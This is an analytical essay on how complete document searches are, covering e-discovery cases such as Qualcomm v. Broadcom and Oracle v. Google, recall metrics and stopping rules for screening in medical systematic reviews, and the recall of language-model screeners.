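Based on this evidence, the trial judge, Rudi Brewster, ruled in August 2007 that Qualcomm could not enforce either patent. In January 2008 Magistrate Judge Barbara Major found that Qualcomm had withheld the documents intentionally and ordered it to pay Broadcom about $8.57 million, minus whatever it paid under an earlier award of legal fees. She also sanctioned six of Qualcomm's outside lawyers and referred them to the State Bar of California for investigation.

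Brewster vacated the sanctions against the six lawyers in March 2008 because Qualcomm's claim of attorney-client privilege had prevented them from defending themselves. After about fifteen months of further evidence-gathering, Major declined in April 2010 to sanction any of them. She still thought the search inadequate and blamed an "incredible breakdown in communication", but she found no bad faith. The lawyers had repeatedly asked whether Qualcomm had taken part in the JVT. By their count, fifteen employees had told them on 31 occasions that it had not, or that it almost certainly or probably had not.

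### An elusion test on Qualcomm's search

An elusion test could not have sampled an email that existed only on Raveendran's laptop, because nobody had collected the laptop's contents. Some of the missing documents may also have been in company databases, and a sample could have included those if the lawyers had counted the databases as part of the collection. The test's result would have depended mostly on whether they did.

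The test would have worked well with a complete sampling frame. If the null set had contained ten million documents, including all 46,000 missing ones, a sample of 2,400 would have included about eleven of the missing documents on average and almost certainly at least one. But if only the 21 emails from the laptop had been missing, the chance of drawing any of them would have been about 0.5%.

Even then, somebody would have had to recognize the emails as relevant. Two of Qualcomm's lawyers read the 21 emails during the trial, and the team still concluded that Broadcom had not requested them. A validation reader who took the same view would have marked them not relevant, and the search would have passed.

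A recall figure might not have revealed the problem either. Major wrote that Qualcomm had produced 1.2 million pages of "marginally relevant" documents. If all those pages count as relevant and the missing documents ran to 300,000 pages, Qualcomm's recall by page was about 80%. That is at the top of the range that the Broiler Chicken protocol treated a decade later as consistent with an adequate review.

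### Google's automatic drafts

Oracle sued Google on August 12, 2010, claiming that the Android phone system infringed its patents and copyrights in Java, a programming platform. Six days earlier, Tim Lindholm, a Google engineer, had emailed Andy Rubin, the head of Android. Google's founders had asked for a study of alternatives to Java, and Lindholm reported that he and a colleague disliked all of them. "We conclude that we need to negotiate a license for Java," he wrote.

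Judge William Alsup (2011), in *Oracle America, Inc. v. Google Inc*, described how the email came to exist in ten versions. Lindholm's computer automatically saved nine drafts during the four minutes he spent writing. In the last minute he added the headings "Attorney Work Product" and "Google Confidential", which appear only in the ninth draft and in the email he sent. Only the sent version named any recipients, one of whom was Ben Lee, a Google lawyer.

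Those details mattered because a party may withhold privileged documents, such as confidential messages written to obtain legal advice, if it lists them in a privilege log. CIO's *Google still trying to remove damning e-mail from court case* reports that one contractor filtered Google's documents with agreed search terms, and attorneys at a second then looked for words such as "privileged" and "confidential" and for lawyers' names in the "to" line. The first eight drafts had none of these features, so Google handed them over. It withheld the ninth draft and the sent version.

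Oracle's lawyers found the drafts among the documents they received. On July 21, 2011, they quoted one at a hearing to support their request to question Lindholm under oath, and they used it again before Alsup that afternoon. By the next evening, Google was demanding the draft back as privileged.

The courts decided that the email had never been privileged. In *Order re the Parties' Joint Discovery Letter of August 5, 2011*, Magistrate Judge Donna Ryu of the US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the email concerned a business negotiation, and that the founders, not the lawyers, had asked Lindholm to look into it. She pointed out that Google's own lead lawyer had read the draft in court and said it was about negotiations. Alsup upheld her ruling. Judge Moore (2012), writing for the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, then rejected Google's petition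 in *In Re Google Inc*.

### What the Lindholm email was worth

Before the trial, both sides treated the email as potentially decisive. Alsup warned Google, "You're going to be on the losing end of this document". Groklaw's *Oracle v. Google* (2012) quotes his ruling that the email was relevant to infringement, willfulness, and damages, since it suggested that Google had no good alternative to Java. The patent blogger Florian Mueller, quoted in eWeek, counted seven failed attempts by Google to keep the email from the jury. Oracle's lawyer displayed it in court in April 2012 and questioned Lindholm about it.

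Google won that first trial anyway. Alsup called the judgment "overwhelmingly in favor of Google", Courthouse News reported. Finding the email did not change the outcome, so it was not a critical item in the strict sense, at least at that trial. Nobody could have known this in 2011, and a lawyer checking a search has to treat such a document as critical until the case is over.

### The chance of drawing a draft

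An ordinary elusion test would not have caught Google's mistake, because none of the ten versions was in the null set. Google had produced eight of them and listed the other two in its privilege log. To check the privilege screen, Google would have had to sample the documents it was about to hand over.

Google told the court in July 2012 that it had sent 97 million documents to its contractor and produced 3.3 million of them. A random sample of 2,400 from the 3.3 million would have had about a 0.6% chance of containing at least one of the eight drafts. The chance would be slightly lower if Google had produced 3.7 million documents, as CIO reported the year before. For a 95% chance, Google would have had to reread about 31% of the 3.3 million, or just over a million documents.

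A reviewer who drew one of the drafts in a sample would probably have let it through, since Google's lead lawyer did not recognize it as privileged and three judges ruled that it was not. The sample would then have counted that as a correct decision, because a privilege check does not measure how much damage a document could do.

Oracle's prospects would have been worse if Google's reviewers had mistakenly marked the drafts irrelevant. Google processed about 94 million documents that it did not produce, and an elusion sample of 2,400 of them would have had about a one in 4,900 chance of including a draft. If the screen had caught all the drafts, they would have gone into the privilege log with the sent version, and no elusion test would have covered them. Legal experts told ARN, a technology trade publication, that in that case the email might never have come to light.

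### Why search errors cluster

A search's recall is the chance that it found any particular document only if the search missed documents at random. In that case, extra copies would make an important document very hard to miss. The consultant's report on the Geneva meeting went to three Qualcomm employees, and one of them forwarded it to six more. If the search had an independent 80% chance of finding each of those nine copies, the chance of missing all nine would have been about one in two million. But Broadcom did not receive the report until after the trial.

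The copies were not independent, because the same decisions about whose files to search affected many of them. Google's eight drafts had a similar problem because they all lacked the same headings and addressees. A screen that looked for those features would miss them all, however well it worked on finished emails.

A keyword search can also miss a whole group of records because of the words they use. While the JVT was still writing its standard, engineers often called it H.26L, so a search for "H.264" could miss the early emails that mattered most. Lindholm's email was short and never mentioned Oracle, patents, lawyers or litigation. People writing to colleagues who already know the background, as he was, often leave out the words an outsider would search for.

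Some errors depend on a record's content. Qualcomm found JVT documents from after September 2003, which did not hurt its case, but missed the earlier ones, which did. Brewster called this inexplicable, and Major cited it as a reason to believe that Qualcomm had hidden the earlier ones on purpose. People who know how records are screened can also change a record's form to influence the result. In a later lawsuit, the US Department of Justice accused Google of training its employees to include lawyers on ordinary business emails so that the emails would look privileged.

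Missing headings or unusual words don't bias a random sample, but a small group of records barely affects the overall elusion rate, even if the search missed all of them. Reviewers can sample suspect groups separately, such as automatic drafts or the mailboxes of people whose files the search skipped, though they first have to think of the group and have access to it. The parties can also disagree about which records to examine, as news publishers and OpenAI later did over ChatGPT conversations.

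Targeted checks would have taken less work in both cases. A search for one term on one laptop found the first 21 Qualcomm emails. All ten versions of Lindholm's email had the same subject line, so Google could have found the eight drafts by searching its outgoing documents for the subject lines of the emails it was withholding.

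## Experiments on whether missed documents say anything new

Nine people at Qualcomm received the Geneva report, and most companies duplicate information in a similar way. Employees forward messages, quote them in replies and repeat facts in minutes and presentations. This did not help Broadcom before the trial, because Qualcomm's search missed every copy, but the strongest defence of an imperfect search relies on duplication. If the missed documents mostly repeat the found ones, a search with 80% recall may still find nearly all the information in the files. Researchers have tested this by looking for subjects that appear only in the missed documents, and by measuring recall separately for important documents.

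### Roitblat's topic studies

In *Is there something I'm missing?* (2020), Herbert Roitblat argues that a lawsuit calls for information and that documents are only a means of getting it. To test the idea, he mixed 1,676 social media posts that other researchers had labelled as microaggressions (remarks that express prejudice against a marginalised group) with 2,000 other posts. The microaggressions served as the relevant documents.

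He first ran all the relevant posts through latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that infers topics from words that tend to occur together. The word "court", for example, might belong to both a legal topic with "judge" and a sports topic with "tennis". The user has to choose the number of topics in advance, and Roitblat chose 100. He assigned each post to its strongest topic. He then trained software to pick out the relevant posts, without giving it the topics, and counted how many of the 100 topics appeared among the posts it found and how many appeared among the posts it missed.

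The first program was a naive Bayes classifier, which compares how often each word occurs in relevant and irrelevant examples. Roitblat trained it on 1,257 relevant posts and 1,500 others, all chosen at random. He counted the training posts as found, since a party to a lawsuit would have to hand them over too. By his count, the search found 1,358 relevant posts and missed 318, a recall of 81%. The found posts covered all 100 topics, and the missed ones covered 93.

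The second program imitated continuous active learning, taking 100 posts at a time until recall reached 81.3%. The found posts again covered all 100 topics, and the 314 missed posts covered 92. No topic appeared only among the missed posts in either run.

The second run is much better evidence than the first. In the first, 1,257 of the 1,358 found posts were training examples that Roitblat had drawn at random before the classifier made any decision. Even a topic with four posts had a 99.6% chance of appearing among those examples. Roitblat also reports that the classifier found 75% of the 419 relevant posts he had kept back for testing, but subtracting the training examples from his total of 1,358 leaves only 101 posts, or 24%. The figures would agree if the classifier had found 318 and missed 101.

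Continuous active learning had no such head start, so the test could have revealed a blind spot for an entire topic, but it found none. This result is useful, but the test was easy to pass, because a program that missed 19% of the posts at random would miss every post in a four-post topic only about once in 800 tries.

### The chance of a new topic

Roitblat (2020), in *FOMO*, a paper named after the fear of missing out, estimates the chance that a topic is absent from the documents a search found but present among those it missed. In his example, a party finds 100,000 relevant documents and misses 25,000. He begins with the highest prevalence p that a topic could have and still, with 5% probability, be absent from everything the party found:

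(1 − p)^100,000 = 0.05

The rule of three again gives a prevalence of about one in 33,000 relevant documents. The chance that such a topic appears at least once among the missed documents is 1 − (1 − p)^25,000, or 53%. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 2.6%. With 60% recall instead of 80%, the result is still only 4.3%.

Roitblat concludes that at 80% recall, at most about 2.6% of cases would have a new topic among the missed documents. His formula does not support that limit, because it gives the probability for one topic at one prevalence. A topic that occurs about once in 112,000 relevant documents has an 8.2% chance of appearing only among the missed documents. A lawsuit can also involve many rare topics. With 50 independent topics at the prevalence Roitblat used, the chance that at least one appears only among the missed documents is about 74%.

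If a search has 80% recall and misses documents at random, it has a 20% chance of missing a fact that appears in only one relevant document.

The same paper adds a second collection of almost 12 million web pages, which a commercial system had sorted into 64 categories. Roitblat had the category labels but not the pages, so he did not train a classifier. He shuffled the labels 2,000 times and counted how many pages he had to go through before every category had appeared. In 95% of the shuffles, 18.4% of the pages were enough. No shuffle required more than about 5.1 million pages.

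Those numbers show how much repetition a large collection can contain. But even the rarest category had around 17 pages, or about one in 704,000. A category with a single page would usually have taken far longer to reach. The pages were also shuffled, so this experiment could not reveal a search that systematically avoids certain pages.

### Why a topic is a poor test of a single document

A topic model identifies patterns of words across documents, and it generally needs several documents to establish a pattern. The rarest of Roitblat's 100 topics contained about four posts. The model assigned a post that made a unique point to whichever existing topic shared the most vocabulary with it, rather than giving it a topic of its own. If the search found any other post on that topic, the topic counted as covered.

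Suppose a carmaker has 100 relevant documents. Ninety-nine are nearly identical weekly reports on a brake part, and in the hundredth an engineer admits that the part failed its tests and the company shipped it anyway. A search that finds only the 99 reports has a recall of 99%. It probably also has perfect topic coverage, because the admission uses the same words about brakes, tests and shipping. A search that finds the admission and one report has a recall of 2% but misses almost no information.

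Roitblat is right that recall can make a search look worse than it is when documents repeat each other. Topic coverage corrects for this at the level of broad subjects, which he compares to the issue tags that lawyers attach to documents. But it does not distinguish a report that a part was tested from an admission that the part failed.

Roitblat anticipates part of this objection. He writes that lawyers and judges often ask him about a more probative document on a topic the search has already found. He answers that such documents can count as a topic of their own, and that nothing about them should make them systematically harder to find. If they are harder to find, he adds, they will probably be in neither the found set nor the missed set.

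The first part of this answer works when there are several such documents. When there is only one, treating it as a separate topic brings back the 20% chance of missing it. The claim that probative documents are no harder to find is also doubtful, because the missing emails in *Qualcomm* came from the years that hurt the company's case. A relevant document that the search did not find is in the missed set by definition, however hard it was to find.

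For some of Roitblat's other evidence, nobody compared the information in the documents. He points out that the lawyers in Blair and Maron's 1985 study were satisfied with what turned out to be 20% recall, which he takes as a sign that 20% may have been enough. They had not read the other 80%, so they could not judge whether it was. He also cites a 2010 study in which two review teams found 49% and 54% of the relevant documents but agreed on only 28% of those that either team had selected. He presumes that both teams found much the same information in different documents.

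He does not rule out finding new facts, but he compares looking for one to paying to search for a lottery ticket that may be worth nothing or the whole case. That is a reasonable way to think about the cost, but his 2.6% is not the chance that a search will find a valuable new fact.

### Recall for sub-issues and important documents

A more direct test is to have people sort the relevant documents by subject and importance, then measure recall for each group. In *Multi-Faceted Recall of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review*, Cormack and Grossman (2015) studied facets, the identifiable sub-issues within a broader request. They simulated reviews with their own evaluation software and found that continuous active learning efficiently reached high recall on each facet as well as overall.

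*TREC 2016 Total Recall Track Overview* (Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest, 2017) gives detailed figures for a larger exercise the next year. It was a competition at the Text Retrieval Conference, a long-running series of search experiments. Teams searched 290,099 emails from Jeb Bush's years as governor of Florida for 34 topics, such as the 2000 election recount. Each time a system submitted an email, a server immediately returned whether it was relevant. The teams also had to declare when they would have stopped searching.

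The assessors marked some relevant emails as "important" and sorted each topic's relevant emails into folders they devised. This produced 348 subtopics, about ten per topic. A second collection held 2.1 million emails from two Illinois governors' administrations, with important emails marked but no subtopics. The table gives average recall at the declared stopping points for the organisers' baseline program, which used continuous active learning, and for two commercial teams that relied partly on human searching.

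| Search | All relevant emails | Important emails | Subtopics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline program, Florida | 94.5% | 96.7% | 94.6% |
| eDiscoveryTeam, Florida | 73.6% | 82.2% | 73.5% |
| catres, Florida | 73.5% | 83.5% | 70.6% |
| Baseline program, Illinois | 94.9% | 96.3% | not measured |

All four searches found a larger share of the important emails than of relevant emails in general. The gap was larger early on. When the baseline program had submitted only as many Illinois emails as there were relevant ones, it had found 75% of the relevant emails and 83% of the important ones. This is good evidence against the worry that software finds the easy, marginal documents and misses the important ones.

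The two commercial teams would still have missed about one important email in six. The averages can also include complete failures on some subtopics. An average recall of 94.6% across 348 subtopics could mean that the program missed a few emails in many of them, or that it missed 18 subtopics altogether and found nearly everything in the rest.

The labels could also omit important emails, because the organisers used searching and machine learning to choose which emails the assessors would read. An important email that those methods failed to find would not have counted as missed. Grossman and colleagues answer that overall recall was similar on collections labelled by independent means, including 800,000 tweets. However, nobody had marked which of the tweets were important, so they cannot show whether recall was also similar for important records.

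### A loss function instead of a pass mark

Courts and parties usually judge recall against a target such as 70% or 75%. Cormack and Grossman, in *Engineering Quality and Reliability in Technology-Assisted Review* (2016), call this a goal-post method and argue that it measures quality badly. Under a 70% target, a review with 69% recall gets the same result as one that found nothing, and a review with 71% gets the same result as one that found everything. The method also does not distinguish between missing documents that are important, marginal or mislabelled.

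They propose a loss function borrowed from quality engineering, which assigns a penalty to every shortfall:

loss = (1 − recall)²

Squaring makes large shortfalls count for much more than small ones. If two reviews both reach 80% recall, their average loss is 0.04. If one reaches 100% and the other 60%, the average recall is the same but the average loss doubles to 0.08. Among methods with the same average recall, the more consistent ones therefore have a lower average loss.

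It can also take importance into account. The reviewer divides the relevant documents into categories, calculates recall for each, and adds up the losses using weights α that sum to one:

loss = α₁(1 − recall₁)² + α₂(1 − recall₂)² + …

Cormack and Grossman suggest that equal weights will often be adequate. Documents in small categories then have more influence, since each makes up a larger share of its category. The formula can include reading effort as another loss, so that a method cannot get a perfect score just by having people read the entire collection.

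In the carmaker example, changing the loss function reverses the ranking of two searches. The first finds all 99 reports but misses the admission, while the second finds the admission and 79 of the reports.

| | Recall | Loss, all documents alike | Loss, reports and admission weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 99 reports, no admission | 99% | 0.0001 | 0.50 |
| 79 reports and the admission | 80% | 0.04 | 0.02 |

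When Cormack and Grossman tried this on real data, importance made less difference. They used 84 topics from an older test collection in which assessors had separated "highly relevant" documents from relevant ones, and compared three rules for ending a search. Under the first rule, the search continues until it has found ten relevant documents chosen at random beforehand. The typical shortfall in recall (the square root of the average loss) was 8.4 percentage points for relevant documents and 5.0 for highly relevant ones. Under the second rule, the search stops when new relevant documents become scarce, and the shortfalls were 1.3 and 0.2 points.

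The third rule also requires a minimum amount of reading. It did slightly worse on highly relevant documents than on relevant ones, but both shortfalls were around a tenth of a point. Across all 249 topics in that collection, reviewers had to read an average of 163,000 of the 528,000 documents under the third rule, compared with 7,600 under the second. Cormack and Grossman call the experiment too small for firm conclusions, though its results agree with those from the Florida and Illinois emails.

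A weighted loss penalizes missing important documents more heavily, but it does not help a lawyer detect those misses. It is easy to calculate in an experiment because assessors have already labelled the important documents. In a live case, somebody would have to estimate recall for the important category from a random sample, which would probably contain none of the critical documents if they were rare.

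### Language models as reviewers

The Redgrave study compared a conventional review by software and contract lawyers with a language model, Relativity's aiR, on the same 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid industry. An expert's random sample of 1,000 documents contained 73 relevant ones. The model had found 64 of these, a recall of 88%, and the conventional review had found 47, a recall of 64%.

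Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, object that these figures come from different tasks. In the conventional review, contract lawyers could reject documents the software had selected, but nobody could overrule the language model's decisions. If the contract lawyers' decisions are final in both reviews, recall is 64% for the conventional review and 59.5% for the model. If the software's decisions are final in both, recall is 97% for the older software and 88% for the model, but the older software reaches 97% by selecting about three-quarters of the collection.

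These percentages count every relevant document equally. Neil Cameron, in *Gen AI TAR*, called the result "nearly expert, entirely binary". The model missed nine relevant documents in the sample, which implies that it missed about 400 in the whole collection, and their importance is unknown. The sample is also too small to measure recall on the most important documents. If one relevant document in a hundred were critical, the 73 in the sample would include fewer than one on average.

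Peer review offers some evidence on whether missed items are important, though the task is quite different from document search. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) compared comments by the language model Opus 4.7 on 20 computer architecture papers with those of human reviewers. The model was more likely to raise a concern if the human reviewer had rated it severe. It missed 111 human comments, of which 41 were minor, 64 moderate and six major. Weighting recall by severity made little difference to how the papers compared, as weighted and ordinary recall had a correlation of 0.99.

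That is encouraging for language models, but the model missed six major flaws, and one can be enough to get a paper rejected. Reviewers also try to state their objections clearly, whereas an employee writing about a defect may have good reason to be vague.

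## When to stop screening medical studies

Medical researchers can measure how much a missed document would have changed their result by adding it to the analysis and recalculating. They do this in systematic reviews, which combine every suitable study of a health question. A review team searches several databases, screens titles and abstracts against fixed criteria, and extracts data from the studies that qualify. It then usually pools the results in a meta-analysis, an average that gives larger studies more weight. *Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews* (Marshall, Marshall and colleagues, 2019) cites an average of 67 weeks from registering a review to publishing it.

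Screening takes up much of that time. A search may return 20,000 abstracts, of which ten are relevant, and guidelines usually ask two people to read each one independently. Missing just one of the ten can leave out most of the patients. If nine trials have 100 patients each and the tenth has 2,000, a team that misses the tenth has a recall of 90% but only 31% of the patients.

If software ranks the abstracts by continuous active learning, most of the relevant studies come up early, and the team could stop long before the end. Deciding when to stop is difficult because the team knows how many relevant studies it has found but not how many remain.

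### Rules of thumb

Some teams estimate the number of relevant studies in advance and stop once they have found that many. *When to stop reviewing* (2026) gives the example of a team that reads 100 of 10,000 records at random, finds five relevant ones and plans to stop once it has found 500. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020), in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, calculated how often this method works for 20,000 documents, 500 of them relevant, with a first sample of 1,000 and a recall target of 95%. In 48% of cases, the estimate is too low and the team stops before reaching the target. In 29%, it is so high that the team reads the whole collection. The method meets the target and saves work in only 23% of cases.

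Other teams stop after a set number of irrelevant abstracts in a row, often 50. The right number depends on how many relevant studies remain, which the team does not know. In Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's tests, this rule missed the 95% recall target 39% of the time. In *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria* (2024), Callaghan, Müller-Hansen and colleagues add that recall was 53% or lower in the worst 5% of runs, a risk they consider unacceptable in any review. Researchers still use the rule. *Performance of Two AI Approaches in ASReview Compared With Manual Screening* (2026), a test on dementia care literature, used it as one of two stopping conditions.

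Legal search has its own stopping rules. One ends a review after 2,399 documents plus 1.2 more for every relevant one found. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (Yang, Lewis and Frieder, 2021) traces this rule to lawyers' "odd fixation" on samples of 2,399 documents. Another rule, the knee method, ends a review when the rate of new relevant documents drops sharply.

Lewis and colleagues call all rules of this kind heuristic, because they rely on patterns that reviews usually follow. A certification rule instead uses a random sample to give a formal guarantee, such as 95% confidence that recall is at least 80%.

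### The hypergeometric test

Callaghan and Müller-Hansen designed a test that gives such a statement for any ranking software:

1. The team chooses a target recall and assumes that it has not yet reached it. This is the null hypothesis.
2. When ranked screening seems to have found most of the relevant studies, the team starts drawing records at random from the unread ones.
3. It calculates the smallest number of relevant records that the unread pile could have held at the start of the draw if recall is still below the target.
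4. It calculates the probability that a random draw from such a pile would contain as few relevant records as this one did. If the probability is below 5%, the team rejects the null hypothesis and stops. Otherwise it keeps drawing.

Let s be the number of relevant studies found before the draw, k the number found during it, and T the target recall. The number in step 3 is

K = (s + k)/T − s + 1, rounded down

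The probability in step 4 comes from the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement. If K of the N unread records are relevant, the probability that a random sample of n contains none of them is about (1 − n/N)^K.

Suppose a team has found 200 relevant studies and has 10,000 records left. Recall would be just above 95% if the team missed ten relevant studies and just below if it missed 11, so K is 11. If 11 remained, the probability of finding none in a random sample of 2,400 records would be about 0.76^11, or 4.9%. The team can therefore stop if such a sample contains nothing relevant.

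Callaghan and Müller-Hansen ran the test 100 times on each of 21 collections from finished reviews, with a 95% target. It stopped too early in 3.3% of runs and saved an average of 15% of the reading. A variant that treats the latest stretch of ranked screening as a random sample stopped too early in only 0.95% of runs and saved 17%. The variant is safe only if the ranked records are at least as likely to be relevant as the unread ones, which seemed to be true in these collections. The random version does not depend on the software, so a poor ranking means the team has to read more but does not reduce recall.

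These savings are modest. The rule of 50 irrelevant abstracts saved 41% on average, though often by stopping too soon.

### Nine studies found and 10,000 abstracts unread

The test is hardest to pass when there are few relevant studies. Suppose ranked screening has found nine and left 10,000 abstracts unread. A single missed study would put recall at nine out of ten, or 90%, below the 95% target, so the team has to rule out even one. A random sample of n unread abstracts would miss that study with probability 1 − n/10,000. This falls to 5% only when n reaches 9,500, so the team has to read that many abstracts to justify leaving the other 500 unread.

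Finding the tenth study along the way makes the task even harder, because the team must then rule out an eleventh. Missing an eleventh would put recall at 91%, and ruling it out requires screening about 9,750 abstracts.

| Relevant studies found | Missed studies that would put recall below 95% | Abstracts to read out of 10,000, if none is relevant |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 9,500 |
| 45 | 3 | 6,300 |
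| 200 | 11 | 2,400 |
| 1,000 | 53 | 550 |

The top row applies to any team that has found 18 or fewer relevant studies. For a team that has found nine, lowering the target to 80% would reduce the reading to about 6,300 abstracts, but the team would have to accept missing up to two studies.

One of the 21 test collections had 5,999 records, 47 of them relevant. The software had found 45 of the 47 after people had read 970 records. Recall was already 96%, but a team in a live review would not have known that. It would have had to rule out three or more relevant records among the remaining 5,029, which means reading about 3,200 of them even if all 3,200 are irrelevant.

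The calculation also assumes that readers recognize a relevant abstract. *Causes of mortality in humanitarian crises requiring coordinated response*, a review protocol from October 2026, cites evidence that a single human screener misses about 13% of eligible studies. A screener with that miss rate who read all 10,000 abstracts would have about an 87% chance of catching the missing study. A second screener with the same miss rate and independent errors would raise that to about 98%.

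### Certification and repeated testing

Lewis and colleagues draw the random sample before the ranked search instead of after it. Reviewers read random records until they have found a set number of relevant ones, then run the search without giving the software those results. They stop when the search has found a preset number of those same relevant records.

In the simplest version, screening stops once the search has found every relevant record in the sample. If recall were still below 80% at that point, those records would all be among the first 80% of relevant records that the search finds. The chance of that is at most 0.8^r for r relevant records in the sample, which falls below 5% once r reaches 14. With the same formula and 5% limit, certifying 70% recall requires nine relevant records in the sample, 90% requires 29 and 95% requires 59.

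These are minimums, and a larger sample often saves work overall. With 457 relevant records in the sample, the team can stop and certify 80% recall once the search has found 380 of them, whereas with 14 it must wait until the search has found them all, and the last may be far down the ranking. In one experiment, the most laborious of 100 runs with 14 sample records took 14 times as much work as the most laborious with 30.

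If a review has only ten relevant studies, the team cannot sample 59 of them. An exact calculation for a group this small shows that a sample would have to include all ten to certify 95% recall. By then the team would have found every relevant study and would not need the certification.

Lewis and colleagues found that almost every earlier certification rule failed to deliver its guarantee. Stopping at an estimated total ignores sampling error and can produce recall estimates above 100%. Many other rules fail because they test repeatedly. A team searches until it seems to be done, samples the unread records and stops if the result is good enough. Otherwise, it adds the sample to the training data, searches some more and tests again. Accept-on-zero testing has the same flaw when teams use it this way. The one valid rule they found was Cormack and Grossman's, which stops once the search has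 found ten random relevant documents. It certifies a recall of 74%, slightly better than the 70% its inventors claimed.

Each extra test gives an inadequate search another chance to pass by luck. If such a search has a 5% chance of passing each test, it has a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten independent tests, unless the search improves in between. Lewis and colleagues avoid this by fixing the stopping point before the search begins. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen test repeatedly and acknowledge making no formal correction for it, but in their simulations the rate of stopping too early stayed close to 5%.

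Under the humanitarian protocol, two people and a language model will each judge a batch of 300 abstracts. The team will revise the instructions and try new batches until the model agrees with the people on at least 98% of a batch. A model whose true agreement is 97% has about a one in five chance of passing on one batch, and about a two in three chance of passing at least once in five batches. Agreement is also a weak measure when relevant studies are rare. If 1% of the abstracts are relevant, a model that rejects every abstract agrees with the people 99% of the time.

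In 2024, Callaghan and colleagues examined guidance from Cochrane, an international network known for its rigorous systematic reviews, and found that it did not recommend stopping screening early. Some teams stop early anyway. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* (2025) identified 96 reviews in which software excluded records that nobody had read. Of these, 57 did not report their stopping rule, and only seven discussed possible biases or limitations.

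### How often a missed study changes the answer

Marshall and colleagues recalculated the main meta-analysis in 2,512 Cochrane reviews after removing the studies that a quicker search would have missed. Searching only PubMed, a large database of medical papers, would have found 89% of the studies. In 81% of the reviews, the pooled odds ratio (the odds of an outcome with treatment divided by the odds without it) changed by less than 5%. In about 10%, it changed by at least 20% or the review lost all its studies. Statistical significance changed in 6.5%.

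A recall of 89% usually gave nearly the same answer, though the simulation assumes that a team would find every study in PubMed. Marshall and colleagues think a 10% risk of a substantial change might be acceptable for an urgent summary, but they favor a fuller search when the results will inform clinical guidelines or drug licensing. They cite a survey of guideline developers and policy makers in which the median acceptable risk of a wrong answer was 10%.

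These meta-analyses had a median of four studies, so losing one could remove a large share of the evidence. Even a missed study that agrees with the others can matter. *The art and science of study identification* (2016) explains that a meta-analysis with fewer studies has less power to detect a real effect. This fits the Cochrane reviews, where results most often changed from significant to not significant.

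Smaller comparisons give mixed results. In *Combining abbreviated literature searches with single-reviewer screening* (2020), seven of nine shortened reviews led to the same conclusion as the full Cochrane review, and the other two had too little information left for a conclusion. *Search methods for prognostic factor systematic reviews* (2021) found that a narrower search changed two of four meta-analyses, one of which fell from ten studies to three. In the 2016 comparison, two reviews had each omitted some studies, but including them would probably not have changed either result.

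### Stopping when the answer is settled

If most missed studies don't change the answer, a team could stop when the answer is clear instead of aiming for a recall target. Fletcher and Stevenson (2026) tried this in *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* on 135 questions about the accuracy of diagnostic tests. For each question, they asked whether the test detected more than 75% of people with the disease, and whether it gave false alarms for fewer than 10% of those without it. They updated the pooled estimate and its 95% confidence interval after each relevant study, and stopped once the whole interval was on one side of the threshold.

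On the detection question, this method required reading 42% of the relevant studies on average, left 74% of all documents unread, and led to the same decision as the full evidence in 93% of cases. On false alarms, it required reading 31% of the relevant studies, left 85% of all documents unread, and led to the same decision in 97% of cases.

That is strong evidence that a team can miss most of the relevant studies and still get the right answer, but weaker evidence for this particular rule. One version of the knee method found 91% of the relevant studies while leaving 75% of documents unread, and its results matched the full evidence in 98% of cases on detection and 99% on false alarms. Fletcher and Stevenson also check the interval after every study, so the review can stop early by chance here too. They included only questions with at least five usable studies, which is more than the typical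 Cochrane meta-analysis has.

*Measuring the impact of screening automation on meta-analyses of diagnostic test accuracy* (2019) recommends screening until the estimates are stable and the team has found at least 15 relevant studies.

In a meta-analysis, each study adds to the evidence, but a single document can settle some other decisions. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (Fletcher and Stevenson, 2026) gives the example of a patent search, where one earlier description of the invention is enough to defeat an application. Fletcher and Stevenson propose that screeners keep reading as long as the expected value of the next document exceeds the cost of reading it.

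Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that one such document is among 10,000 unread records in random order. Finding it would save £1 million. The next record has a one in 100,000 chance of being that document, so reading it is worth £10. At £2 a record, the company should keep reading, even though a sample of 2,400 would probably find nothing. Under Fletcher and Stevenson's own formula, reading the record would be worth only £1, so the company would stop. The formula includes the 10% twice, once in the chance of finding the document and again in the value of knowing the truth, so it undervalues searches for documents that probably do not exist.

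A lawyer looking for a decisive email is in much the same position as the patent searcher, so the evidence that medical reviews can tolerate missed studies does not apply well to critical documents in a lawsuit.

### What language models miss

Language models can screen every abstract, so reviewers don't have to decide when to stop, but the models can still miss relevant studies. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (2025) tested a system called otto-SR on 32,357 records from five reviews. The system found 96.7% of the relevant studies, while graduate-level human researchers found 81.7%. Both wrongly included about the same share of irrelevant studies.

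The system then repeated and updated 12 Cochrane reviews. It found 114 eligible studies, compared with the original teams' 64, and in the median review it wrongly excluded none. After people had checked its output, two reviews had newly significant results and one had lost its significance. Some of the extra studies may be newer than the original reviews, so the Cochrane teams may not have missed all of them. The results still suggest that human screening is a poor standard for judging completeness.

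Other tests found lower recall. In *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening*, Yamoah, Schroeder and colleagues (2026) trained a small model for one review, and it found 91% of the relevant records. The model gave identical answers on every run, so rerunning it would not recover any of the missing 9%. *Closing the screening gap but not the writing gap* (2026) reports a recall of 86% in a liver disease review, with an interval from 65% to 97%.

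Most of the abstracts missed in that review did not clearly describe complex methods or patient groups. *Accuracy of Large Language Models for Literature Screening in Thoracic Surgery* (2025) found that models apply the inclusion criteria too strictly, while people tend to keep doubtful abstracts for a closer look. Looser instructions raised recall to 98%, but the researchers wrote them after examining the model's mistakes.

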